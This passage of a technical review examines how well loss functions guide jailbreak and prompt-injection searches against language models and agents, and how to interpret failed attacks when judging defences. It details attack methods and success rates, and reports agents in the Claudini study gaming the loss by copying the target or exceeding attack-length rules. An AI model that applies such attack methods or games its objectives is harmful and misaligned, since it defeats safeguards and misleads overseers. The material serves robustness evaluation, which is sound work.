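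Their success rates are weaker evidence against the loss than they seem. Trying every candidate instead of one per request raised the number of successes from 6 in 30 requests (20%) to 23, but more attempts would produce most of that increase even if the loss were an excellent guide. A fairer test compares the lowest-loss candidate with one picked at random from the same search.

The paper reports enough numbers for a rough version of that test. For the Llama-2 requests on which any candidate worked, an average of about 12,300 candidates succeeded, and the paper elsewhere reports 192,000 candidates per request. A randomly picked candidate would therefore succeed about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for the candidate with the lowest loss. On the less robust Vicuna-7B, the figures are about 72% and 93%. Picking by loss was clearly better than picking at random, although the random pool includes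 candidates from early in the search, which are easy to beat.

Liao and Sun also searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests, and saved the lowest-loss suffix from each step, which gave 257 for Llama-2. On 100 test requests, the suffix with the lowest loss succeeded on 39%, while the average saved suffix succeeded on 11% or 12%. On their set of 30 requests, the suffix with the lowest loss did worse than the average one, succeeding on 23% compared with about 42%, assuming the pool for that average was again 257. More than half of the 100 requests were included because an earlier attack had failed on them, so the two sets differ in difficulty, but it is not obvious why that would reverse the order. The reversal is a good reason not to judge a loss by one selected suffix.

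It is reasonable to test the lowest-loss candidate, but not by itself. If generating the responses is practical, the tester can take a few dozen low-loss candidates from different stages of several searches and choose among them by measured success.

### Pooling models and requests

Combining the results from several models can reverse the apparent effect of the loss. Here are made-up results for 200 attacks on two models, with one response per attack:

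| Target loss | Model A | Model B | Both models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) | 32 of 100 succeed (32%) |
| 2 or above | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 1 of 20 succeeds (5%) | 49 of 100 succeed (49%) |

Low-loss attacks succeed more often on each model but less often in the pooled column, because 80 of the 100 low-loss attacks were on Model B, which is much harder to attack. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it disappears when both models are given equal weight. The average success rate is then 50% for the low-loss attacks and 32.5% for the others.

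Real models could easily produce such a table. Model A might often comply in words other than the target text, while Model B might write the target text and then change the subject. The same loss would then correspond to different success rates on the two models, and comparisons across many models require separate methods.

Pooling attacks on different requests tends to make a loss look more predictive than it is. Suppose a model rarely refuses questions about paper boats but almost always refuses questions about paper cranes. Nearly any attack on the boat request has a low loss and succeeds, while nearly any attack on the crane request has a high loss and fails. Loss and success are therefore strongly related across the two requests. But a search uses the loss to choose between attacks on the same request, and the loss may be useless for that.

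This complicates the best published evidence for the target loss. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) built a search that writes its attacks in ordinary prose. In each round, one language model writes 16 prompts. A second receives prompts from that batch, ranked by target loss, and explains why some rank better than others. A third turns the explanation into instructions for the next round. They ran the search for 15 rounds on each of 50 HarmBench requests, judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier and checked the reported successes by hand.

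One of the models Sabbaghi and colleagues targeted was Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against attacks. The loss stayed well above that on the ordinary Llama-3-8B, but the search still succeeded on 44% of the requests. To find out why, they plotted successful and failed attempts separately. On average, the successful ones had a lower loss at both the start and the end of the search. They conclude that the relative loss can still be informative when the absolute loss remains high.

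The gap in loss before any refinement suggests that some of the difference comes from the requests. All the searches began from the same template, so those that started with a lower loss were probably for easier requests. Comparing successful and failed prompts for the same request would show how much of the gap remains.

Another of their checks avoids this problem by reversing the order of the prompts, so that the model writing the feedback received the high-loss prompts as the better ones. Its explanations reversed too, and the attack success rate dropped. Since the requests did not change, the order of the losses must have contained information the search could use. This supports using the loss to guide a search, but it doesn't show how well the loss would work for picking the best finished prompt.

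The successful responses from Llama-3-8B-RR did not begin with the target text, and some began with a refusal and then complied. The loss was therefore informative about success even though the model never wrote the text whose probability the loss measures. This is probably because a prompt that makes the model more likely to comply raises the probability of many compliant openings, including the target text, even if the target text remains improbable.

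On R2D2, another model trained to resist attacks, the loss fell to zero and the search succeeded on every request. A tester who used R2D2 to set a loss cut-off would have dismissed every working attack on Llama-3-8B-RR.

Many searches also minimise the average loss over a set of training requests. An average of 0.5 over ten requests can mean a loss of 0.5 on each, or 0.1 on nine of them and 4.1 on the tenth. The search can keep lowering the average by reducing the loss on requests where the attack already works. *Breadth Beats Depth* identifies this as a weakness of GCG-based methods, which can overemphasise easy requests. A tester who receives only the average should ask for the loss on each request.

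### Scoring only the first word

Some researchers use a proxy that considers only the first token of the response and takes even less compute than the target loss. The first token often determines whether the model refuses, but the proxy is still imperfect, and one recent paper measured part of its error.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for small changes to a model's internal state that would make it refuse a request it had answered under a jailbreak. Because generating a full response after every change would take too long, they compare the model's probabilities for the first token with those it had for the original request, which it refused. They assume that the closer the two sets of probabilities are, the closer the model is to refusing.

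This only works if refusals and successful jailbreaks begin differently. When a refusal was paired with a successful jailbreak of the same request, the two responses began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs (10.0%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 82 of 1,504 pairs (5.5%) for Gemma-2-2B.

Those percentages are the share of pairs that the first word can't separate, and they are only part of the proxy's error rate because it can also be wrong about the other pairs. A changed model might refuse with "Sorry" when it had refused the original request with "I", and the proxy would count this as a failure to refuse.

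Many of the shared first words are probably "I", which models often use to begin a refusal. In one failure case Kumar and Ahuja describe, the jailbreak asks for several pieces of writing under Roman numerals, so the successful response also begins with "I". With a harmless request, the refusal might be "I can't help with origami" and the successful response "I. Fold the sheet in half". In another of their cases, the model writes a short refusal and then answers the request anyway.

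These figures also pool pairs from attacks by 35 jailbreak methods. Shared first words were rare for most methods but very common for a few, so a tester who used one of those few would have a nearly useless proxy despite the 10% average. Kumar and Ahuja argue that this is manageable because testers can largely predict which methods will have this problem. They also had the HarmBench classifier judge full responses for 50 of the Llama cases. Their method again induced refusal more often than the two it was compared with, so the first word was good enough for ranking those three methods.

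### Searches that game the loss

A loss that predicts success among ordinary attacks may stop predicting it once someone optimises for a low loss in a new way. In *Claudini*, for example, AI agents wrote search methods and tested them on the artificial task of finding a 15-token input that makes a model output a random sequence of 10 tokens. The researchers chose random sequences so that a method could only do well by lowering the loss effectively.

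An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a way around this within eight attempts. Because the input was longer than the target, its method could copy the target into the starting input. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this shortcut reached an average loss of 0.04 on held-out sequences, the lowest of any method. The best method by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, and existing methods stayed above 2 even with automatically tuned settings.

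The researchers also tried the methods on their "Hacked" prompt-injection test, against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the Claude method succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. The shortcut did worse than the tuned methods, even though its held-out loss was about 50 times lower. Ranking the other two methods by loss would have put them in the right order.

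Only a test that measured success in the intended setting could expose the shortcut, because copying works on every held-out sequence. Copying probably failed on the injection test because the input there also contained a user's instruction, and the model had been trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The input in the artificial task contained nothing else to follow.

Held-out data do reveal a cruder form of gaming. In another run, a Claude agent ran out of real improvements and began to use longer attacks than the rules allowed, try many random seeds, and start each search from the best earlier result. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks didn't improve on held-out requests. This fits the study's safety-classifier results, where held-out loss tracked success and training loss did not.

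A method that does poorly on such a task can also work well in practice. Across five models, the response-based REINFORCE-GCG had an average loss of about 16 on the random sequences, compared with 4.4 for ordinary GCG. Yet Beyer and colleagues found that it jailbroke all four models they tested more often than GCG did. *Claudini* had replaced REINFORCE-GCG's judge with a count of matching tokens, which removes the part that makes the method effective for jailbreaks. It cautions that a poor rank on this task doesn't make a method weak. Before using a published ranking by loss to choose an attack, a tester should therefore check whether anyone has compared that ranking with success on the same kind of task.

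## What happens when the objective is changed

Comparing losses with success rates tests how well a loss ranks attacks that a search has already produced. It can't measure how many working attacks the search missed because it was minimising the wrong loss. Researchers can measure that by running the same search twice on the same model and requests, once with the usual target loss and once with a different objective. If nothing else changes, the difference in attack success rate shows how much the search missed with the usual loss.

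Changing the objective usually changes something else too. The new objective may need more computation per round, so attacks run for the same number of rounds may use different amounts of computation. It may also be easier to minimise, which can raise the success rate even if the new objective is no closer to the attacker's real aim.

### Choosing a better target text

The smallest change is to keep the target loss and replace the target text. Zhu and colleagues choose a separate opening for each model and each request. They generate candidate openings with models that other developers have fine-tuned to stop refusing. They score each candidate by its follow-through rate under prefilling, estimated from 25 sampled continuations, to guard against a misspecified objective. They also score it by its loss before the search begins, to guard against an overconstrained objective.

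The two scores often conflict, because longer openings tend to have better follow-through but a higher starting loss. The probability that a response begins with an opening and then succeeds is the product of the opening's probability and its follow-through rate, so taking logarithms would give both scores equal weight. Zhu and colleagues instead give the logarithm of the follow-through rate a weight of 20, so doubling that rate offsets about 14 extra points of starting loss (if the logarithm is natural). A large weight makes sense because the search will later lower the loss but cannot directly improve the follow-through.

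In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues report that replacing GCG's default targets raised its success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. In their 2024 preprint, the rates are 14.1% and 79.5%, each averaged over 50 requests and four GCG runs. GCG wrote the entire 40-token prompt in those runs, and their own judge, based on Llama-3.1-70B, rated one greedy response per attack.

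The preprint also breaks down the results for the more common attack, a 20-token suffix after the request. The follow-through rates are the same rough estimate as before:

| Model | Refused, old target | Refused, new target | Follow-through, old | Follow-through, new | Succeeded, old | Succeeded, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 72.3% | 70.0% | 47% | 80% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.6% | 23.7% | 24% | 72% | 12.8% | 54.6% |
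| Llama-3.1 8B | 48.3% | 18.0% | 32% | 55% | 16.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 4.0% | 17.0% | 12% | 51% | 11.2% | 42.0% |

On Gemma-2, refusals became four times as common, yet the success rate nearly quadrupled. A tester who tracked only refusals would have concluded that the attack had weakened. On Llama-3, refusals fell and follow-through rose. The change in follow-through alone would have raised success to about 39%, compared with about 18% for the change in refusals alone. The old objective's main fault on Llama-3 was therefore misspecification, although its rigid wording also did some harm.

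A second comparison in the preprint comes close to the thought experiment of Tramèr and colleagues, in which a perfect optimiser minimises the loss. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens gives the search more freedom and generally lowers the final loss. With the standard target text, success rates on the three newer models barely changed, going from 12.8% to 16.4%, from 16.8% to 16.5% and from 11.2% to 9.5%. With the new targets, they rose by 15, 8.5 and 9 percentage points. On Llama-2, the success rate doubled even with the standard target, probably because most failures were refusals, which a stronger search can reduce.

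Zhu and colleagues also tried letting the model use any of four openings, by minimising

−log Σ p(opening | input), with the sum over the four openings.

With the 20-token suffix, this raised success on Llama-3.1 from 45% to 60% but changed it by two points or less on the other models. Extra alternatives seem to matter less once the search has one well-chosen opening.

Both searches ran for 1,000 rounds with the same settings, so they took about the same computation. Choosing the openings took additional computation, and Zhu and colleagues list the need to sample many continuations as a limitation of their method. Spending that additional computation on more rounds with the old target would probably not have closed the gap, because most attacks failed even when the standard opening was prefilled, which is equivalent to a loss of zero.

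More seriously, the same judge helped choose the openings and rated the results, so the method may have favoured openings that this judge overrates. However, the paper reports similar relative gains with the HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT judges. The new targets also raised the success rate of AutoDAN, a search that writes more readable prompts, from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama-3 and from 19.7% to 36.0% on Gemma-2.

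### Rewarding the model's own responses

A well-chosen opening is still a fixed text that someone picked before the search began. Geisler and colleagues remove this restriction by optimising the expected reward,

J(input) = Σ p(y | input) × R(y), with the sum over every response y,

where R(y) is the judge's score for the response, between 0 and 1. If that score is the true probability that the response is harmful, J is exactly the attack's success probability. A higher J then always means a stronger attack, so the objective is consistent.

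A program can estimate J by averaging the scores of sampled responses. The average approaches J as the number of samples grows, which is why Geisler and colleagues call the objective asymptotically consistent. A program can already compute the target loss exactly, but that value isn't the success probability, and more computation won't bring it closer.

To use J in a search like GCG, the program also needs its gradient. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

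∇J = Σ p(y | input) × R(y) × ∇log p(y | input).

This is again an average over the model's own responses. The program can generate a few responses, have the judge score them, and treat each as a target text weighted according to its score. Williams introduced this technique, called REINFORCE, in 1992 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

The ordinary target loss is a special case of this estimate. Suppose the sampler always returns "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane", whatever the model would write, and the judge always gives it a score of 1. The only term left is ∇log p(target text | input), which GCG already uses. This is a biased estimate of ∇J because the target text counts as a typical response even if the model almost never writes it, and as a success even though nobody has checked. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce the bias, because they are all the same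 text.

To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues compare each response with the others from the same round. Suppose three responses to the crane request score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting the average of the other two from each score gives weights of 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The search then tries to make the first response more probable and the other two less probable. Each round uses new responses, so the targets change as the attack develops.

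The practical version uses at most four responses per round:

- the standard target text, which the model extends to as many as 128 tokens
- the current greedy response
- one random sample
- the most probable harmful response found so far, once there is one

The opening of the standard target text always counts as at least half successful, whatever score the judge gives it, so that the search has a direction at the start. The new objective therefore still includes the old proxy, though the search can abandon it when it finds something better.

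### How much the fixed target missed

On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. Geisler and colleagues also changed the objective in PGD (projected gradient descent), a search that optimises a continuous version of the prompt and then converts it into tokens. PGD's success rate rose less, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. The gain on Llama 3 was thus 38 percentage points with GCG but 12 with PGD, so an estimate of how much the target loss misses applies only to the search that produced it.

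Both versions of GCG ran for 500 rounds, but a round of the new version took 9.4 times as long on average in the paper's timing experiment. Geisler and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 rounds, which takes slightly longer than 500 rounds of the new version. On Llama 3, the response-based searches still did better at most time budgets. That test used only 50 requests, but its results make it unlikely that extra computation explains the whole gain.

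Another part of the gain may come from checking whether an attack has succeeded. When Geisler and colleagues added only a random response to the fixed target, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 stayed at about 35%. Adding the most probable harmful response raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it to 73%. Most of the improvement came once the search could detect a successful attack and keep it.

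Ordinary GCG has no such check, and Liao and Sun had found that it often discards working inputs. A useful control would be ordinary GCG with a judge that rates the greedy response in every round, keeping the input with the best rating. The paper's experiments with mixed objectives don't quite provide this control, because every version that used the new objective at all also used it to pick the final prompt.

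### The circuit-breaker result

Geisler and colleagues' most quoted result is that attack success rose from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. But more than the objective changed between those two figures. In the controlled comparison, which used the standard target text as the starting response and all 200 requests, success rose from 2% to 23%.

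The 50% rate comes from a search that started with a harmful response an earlier attack had obtained from the undefended Llama 3, and it covers only requests on which that attack had succeeded. If those were 73% of the 200 requests, as the main results suggest, and the search would have failed on all the others, the rate over the whole set would be about 37%. The better starting response evidently helped, so the search's information changed as well as its objective.

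Even the controlled result calls for caution, because Beyer and colleagues found a gain of only one percentage point, with either one sample or 50, when they used the response-based GCG on a circuit-breaker model and measured success with StrongREJECT. The requests and settings were not identical. The judges may also disagree about this model, since Geisler and colleagues found that it often begins to stutter late in its responses. A response that starts harmfully and then breaks down could pass the HarmBench classifier but get a low StrongREJECT score.

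Replacing only the target text helped less on this model. GCG succeeded 14% of the time with openings chosen by Zhu and colleagues' method. Geisler and colleagues compare this with 50% for their own objective.

### Matching only the first few tokens

The target loss also penalises differences that don't matter to an attacker. If the target text continues with "Step 1:" and the model would put those words in bold, the loss rises even though the instructions are the same. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such penalties from GCG with two changes. They computed the loss only on the first few tokens of the target text. They also included the target text in the input and guided the model to begin with it, so that a model that complied would be more likely to use those words.

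They optimised one attack on 20 HarmBench requests for 500 steps, tested it on 200, and averaged three runs. These are the success rates on the model used in the search, according to the HarmBench classifier:

| Model | Ordinary GCG | Fewer tokens in the loss | Target text in the input | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 31.5% | 25.8% | 51.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 50.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 77.8% |

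Relaxing the loss by itself did not help. The drop in attack success on Llama-3 is well within the variation between runs (the standard deviation for ordinary GCG was 28 percentage points), but the drop on Llama-2 is too large to dismiss easily. When the model's compliant answer begins differently from the target text, the first tokens of the target carry little information about success, and ignoring the later tokens discards the information they held. With the target text in the input, the relaxed loss did much better on Llama-3 and slightly worse on Llama-2.

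Most of the gain thus came from making the model's own answer match the target text. Loss measurements support this. In Llama-3's normal answers to harmless requests, the loss on the first ten tokens ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. After an ordinary GCG search, the loss on the target text was still far above that range. With both changes, it fell mostly within it. The ordinary search had been optimizing for an opening that the model would not produce even when it complied.

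The attacks ran for the same number of steps, and computing a loss on fewer tokens takes no more computation. But adding the target text to the input changes the attack as well as the objective, so the rise from 31.5% to 85.2% overstates the effect of changing the objective alone. It also makes copying more likely, which Thompson and Sklar had seen end in refusals. Here the classifier accepted most of the responses, although it sometimes accepts incomplete ones. The average success rate on seven models not used in the search also rose, from 18.4% to 50.3%, so the changes did more than fit the attack to Llama-3.

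### A promise or the exact tool call

For attacks on agents, an obvious fix for a misspecified target seems to be using the tool call itself as the target. In the calendar example, an agent that writes the exact call to `create_event` will normally add the lunch, so a loss of zero on that call practically guarantees success. With the target "I will add a team lunch on Friday", the loss can be zero even if the agent never adds the lunch.

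Hofer and colleagues compared sentence and JSON targets for GCG on a reduced set of test cases, and the sentence target had the higher success rate. They had chosen the sentence target for their main experiments because JSON takes many tokens and a small error can break it.

Length alone makes a large difference. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 12-token sentence has a probability of 28% and a 40-token call 1.5%. The JSON target also requires a specific field order and spacing, and allows no remark before the call. It is badly overconstrained, though nearly free of misspecification. Unequal effort is unlikely to explain the JSON search's worse result, because scoring a longer target takes more computation per step, so the search would have had more computation at an equal number of steps.

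This limits what a change of objective can reveal. The success rate depends both on how well the objective matches the attacker's aim and on how far the search can optimize it. A stronger search might reverse the order of these two targets. Prefilling can separate the two influences. With the injection in place, a tester supplies the sentence as the start of the agent's response and counts how often the correct call follows. If it follows 90% of the time, targeting the sentence instead of the JSON lowers the success rate only slightly. If it follows 20% of the time, a search that could reach the JSON target could succeed much more often.

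In the same paper, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and GCG 24.1%. This difference is larger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two searches also generate candidates in completely different ways. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation within a reasonable compute budget.

### The cost of generating during the search

An objective based on responses gives up some of the time that the target loss saves. Geisler and colleagues timed each part of a GCG round on Llama 3, with 512 candidates. These are the times in seconds:

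| Version of GCG | Generating responses | Judging them | Computing the gradient | Choosing among the candidates | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | none | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Response-based, short harmless responses | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Response-based, long harmful responses | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 13.2 |

Most of the extra time goes on scoring 128-token responses instead of a 26-token target. Generation takes less time because the program generates responses only for the current input, then uses teacher forcing to find how probable each of the 512 candidates makes those same texts. PGD produces only one new prompt per step, so its generation time is spread over fewer candidates, and its steps took 33 times as long.

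The search still relies on a proxy loss within each round, so a candidate gets no credit if it makes the model comply in words unlike any of the stored responses. Unlike ordinary GCG, the search rebuilds the proxy every round from what the model has just written.

Scoring each candidate by its own responses would avoid the problem, but the estimates would be far too noisy. Suppose one input succeeds 10% of the time and a slightly changed one succeeds 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, we would need nearly 700 responses to each input. For 512 candidates, that is about 350,000 responses per round.

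Geisler and colleagues found even their one random response too noisy for choosing among candidates, so they left it out of that step. The choice therefore depends mainly on the greedy response and on stored texts. Once the greedy response is harmful, the search accepts a new input only if the greedy response to that input is also harmful. The reported success rates also come from greedy responses, so they may improve more than the success rate under sampling.

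### When every response fails

An expected reward gives no guidance if every response gets the same score. If three responses all score 0, the weights in the earlier calculation are all 0, and so is the gradient. The target loss doesn't have this problem, because it falls when an opening becomes a thousand times more probable, even if the opening is still very unlikely.

Geisler and colleagues in effect add an extra response with a score of 0.1 to the comparison. If all the real responses fail, each gets a slightly negative weight, and the search moves away from them. But most ways to avoid a particular refusal don't lead to folding instructions, so the search still depends on the standard target text to point it towards compliance. Because the judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, Geisler and colleagues got more information by having it rate the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of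 each response as well as the whole response.

Tool calls make the problem worse, because a state check returns only success or failure and random injections almost never succeed. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue that a more compliant model isn't necessarily more likely to make the right call with the right arguments, so they don't use a target text. They train a small language model by reinforcement learning to write the last part of an injection, and reward it when AgentDojo's state check shows that the agent has carried out the attacker's goal. Their training method compares injections within a group, so the model would learn nothing from a group in which every injection failed.

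To fill this gap, they ask GPT-4o-mini whether the new injection or the best one so far is more likely to work. They add its estimated probability that the new one is better to the reward, and adjust the weight of this term during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes. The term is effectively a new proxy loss. It depends on the text of the injections, the goal and the context, so it can favour an injection that merely looks persuasive.

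On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the trained attacks succeeded in 58.0% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best of six handwritten templates. On GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. The comparison did not control for search or computation. The method could query the agent up to 260 times per case, while each template was a fixed text. The results show that a search can work without a target text, but they don't measure how much the target loss misses.

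Chen and colleagues also rewarded the search when the agent completed the user's task. On GPT-5-nano, the completion rate was 80.4% without an attack and 90.2% under attack. They attribute such increases to the reward, which favours injections that leave the user's task intact. Selection could also explain part of the increase, since agents vary from run to run and the search stops once a run achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's. If the reported rates come from those same runs, selection could also have inflated the attack success rate, and rerunning each final injection would show by how much.

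### Judges as targets of the search

A search can exploit the mistakes of the judge that guides it, so the expected reward is asymptotically consistent only relative to that judge. With unlimited samples, a search guided by a faulty judge would become very good at getting high scores from that judge.

In their main GCG experiments, Geisler and colleagues used the same HarmBench classifier to guide the search and to measure success. They report no systematic problems in a random sample of responses. Their PGD experiments are a somewhat better check because a smaller HarmBench judge guided the search and the usual one measured success. The new objective still had a higher success rate on all five models. However, the two judges come from the same project and may make the same mistakes.

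Gaming the score that guides the search distorts the reported result less when success is measured independently of that score. In Chen and colleagues' setup, an injection that only gets a high score from GPT-4o-mini wastes queries but fails the state check. In a jailbreak test that uses one judge throughout, a response that the judge wrongly accepts counts as a success, so the new objective appears to have found something the target loss missed.

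## Interpreting an attack that failed

Suppose a developer trains a model to keep refusing origami questions under attack, runs GCG on 50 requests, gets one success and calls the model robust. A reviewer then has to decide what the 2% success rate proves. There are four possible explanations:

- The model resists attacks, as the developer claims.
- The search was too weak to find an input that works.
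- The loss was wrong, so the search preferred inputs that don't work.
- The measurement missed successes.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same evaluation. The first, resistance, is the hardest to establish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In practice, a reviewer can make resistance more plausible by ruling out the other three explanations, but cannot prove it.

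### Ruling out the measurement

It makes sense to check the measurement first because this needs no new search. The reviewer can ask for a sample of the responses the judge rejected and look for successes the judge missed. For an agent, the reviewer also needs to know how often it completes the same action when the user requests it, since an agent that writes invalid tool calls will appear robust. Even if the measurement is flawless, no successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%.

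Measuring an attack with both a strict and a loose success criterion can show how many successes the strict one might have missed. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced a defence of the same name, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input. In its tests, the injected instruction tells the model to print "Hacked", and an attack succeeds only if the response begins with that word. This criterion misses responses that do the user's task first and print the word afterwards. The paper therefore also counts responses that contain the word anywhere, which includes every success but also responses that only repeat the injected instruction. The true number of successes lies between the two counts, so if both are near zero, the strict criterion can't have missed many.

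### Reading the loss and the success rate together

If the measurement is correct, the final target loss helps narrow down the other explanations. In the table below, a loss is low if every target token is the model's most probable next token, so greedy decoding produces the target text. It is high if it stays well above the loss the same search reaches on an undefended version of the model.

| Final loss | Measured success | What this suggests | Checks that separate the explanations |
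|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The loss was wrong, the judge missed successes, or the tester computed the loss on a different input from the one the model received | Rebuild the prompt and recompute the loss; read the responses; prefill the target text with the attack in place; try a second objective |
| High | Low | The search was too weak, the target text doesn't suit the model, or the model resists | Attack an undefended control model; add compute and new starting points; try random proposals; prefill the target text; try a second objective |
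| High | High | The model complies in words other than the target text, or the judge accepts failures | Read the accepted responses; compute the loss on the openings the model actually writes |

When the proxy loss and the attack's success rate are both low, a better search for a prompt that produces the same target text won't help, because the model already writes that text. If the model writes "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" and then changes the subject, the developer has shown only that this opening doesn't lead to instructions. The reviewer should ask for an attack with a second objective, such as a different opening or a score based on full responses. If that attack also fails after a serious search, it becomes more plausible that the model is resistant.

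A high loss with low success is harder to interpret, but prefilling the response helps. Suppose the tester keeps the attack in the input, supplies the opening of the response and finds that 30 of 50 continuations contain folding instructions. The model often does the task once it has begun, so a stronger search might get it to begin. If none of the 50 continuations succeeds, more compute spent on eliciting that opening would probably be wasted. Neither result proves resistance, because the model might comply after an opening that nobody tried.

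The undefended control is the same attack, run with the same settings and requests on the model without the defence. If the attack succeeds on 85% of requests without the defence and 2% with it, the defence stopped an attack that otherwise works. If it succeeds on only 4% without the defence, the attack is poor and the defence accounts for little of its failure. The control also helps the reviewer interpret the final loss, since a loss of 9 is more informative if the same search reaches 0.3 on the undefended model.

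Attacks that often succeed despite a high loss can have a low reported success rate only if the tester uses a loss cut-off to decide which attacks to test. Such a cut-off could have discarded the attacks that worked on Llama-3-8B-RR.

### Weak searches

The "Hacked" test is useful for detecting weak searches because its loss measures almost exactly what counts as success. The response must begin with the target word, so an input that makes this word the most probable opening succeeds under greedy decoding. If a search fails on this test, either the search was too weak or the model is robust to the attack.

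Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) show in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that the search was too weak in SecAlign's case. Ordinary GCG, run for 500 steps from a row of exclamation marks, succeeded on 6% of 50 examples against a version of Llama-3-8B with this defence. They then attacked an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during its defensive training, when the defence was still weak. They used the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. Across three defended models, this raised the success rate to as much as 96%.

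Both attacks used the same target loss, and ordinary GCG barely improved when given as many steps as the checkpoint method. On 20 further examples, each with a different injected instruction and target text, the checkpoint method succeeded on 80% and ordinary GCG, with the same number of steps, on 15%. Working suffixes therefore existed, but GCG couldn't reach them from its usual starting point. A reviewer who asked only for more steps would have seen little improvement and might have concluded that the model was resistant.

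A second objective can also give the search a better starting point. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, first searched for tokens that made the model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier tokens when predicting the next one) concentrate on the injected instruction. They then continued with ordinary GCG and the ordinary target loss. With 25 adversarial tokens, success against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B rose from 32.5% to 57.5% of 40 examples. The attention loss may have led the search to a region where minimising the target loss worked better, so the gain doesn't show that the target loss was wrong.

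Searches that use a language model to write the attacks can also fail because of that model. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker in TAP, 37% of the outcomes were empty injections because the model had refused to write any. Changing its instructions and the scoring reduced this to 2%. In the version of TAP that looks for one injection to use on many tasks, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised the success rate on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%. The attacked model, the evaluator and the settings stayed the same, so the lower rate was largely due to the attacker model.

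Even the position of the adversarial tokens affects how often an attack succeeds. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on AgentDojo's office tasks and succeeded about 3% of the time when they placed 30 adversarial tokens after the attacker's instruction. When they split the tokens before and after the instruction, they succeeded about 14% of the time. A developer who tests only suffixes could report the lower figure in good faith.

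### Random proposals in place of gradients

A tester can find out what the gradient contributes to GCG by proposing token replacements at random and leaving the rest of the search unchanged, so that it still keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

Hofer and colleagues compared random proposals with gradient-based ones on Qwen3-4B, using AgentDojo's Slack and office tasks. Attacks with random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for attacks with gradients. At least one of four runs succeeded on about 67% of task pairs with random proposals and 50% with gradients. The two suites together contain only 40 task pairs, so chance could explain the advantage of random proposals, and the safer conclusion is that gradients gave no visible benefit.

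Pandya and colleagues made the same comparison for the loss itself, using the "Hacked" test. For each of 50 examples, they ran both versions from the same random starting tokens, with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. They then subtracted the best loss reached with random proposals from the best loss reached with gradients. The difference averaged close to zero, but its standard deviation across individual runs was 8.4, and either version could reach a much lower loss than the other. A difference of 8.4 in summed loss changes the probability of the target text by a factor of more than 4,000, so luck affected the results far more than the gradient did. Averaging several runs per example reduced the standard deviation to 2.5.

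The likely reason is that a gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the input, while replacing a token is a large change. The gradient's prediction may therefore not hold for the new token.

This weakens the argument that GCG must be a severe test because it uses the model's weights. It also means that someone who can obtain output probabilities but not the weights could run much the same search, since random proposals need only the probability of the target text. Because results vary so much between runs, several new starts may be a better use of compute than one long run.

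The comparison doesn't show whether the target loss is any good, because both versions use it to choose among the candidates. If the loss favours an agent that promises to act over one that acts, both searches have that fault. The loss evidently contains some useful information, since GCG did much better than unselected random tokens in Hofer and colleagues' main tests. Testing the loss requires changing the objective while keeping the attack's other settings the same. When Geisler and colleagues did that on Llama 3, GCG's success rate roughly doubled, so the original loss was limiting the attack in that jailbreak test.

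### Uninformative gradients in image classifiers

Gradients normally work very well for attacking image classifiers, and a defence can look strong simply by making them useless. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few values before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The classifier itself may be as easy to fool as before.

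Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes. Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative, like the rounding. Others add randomness, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group passes the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

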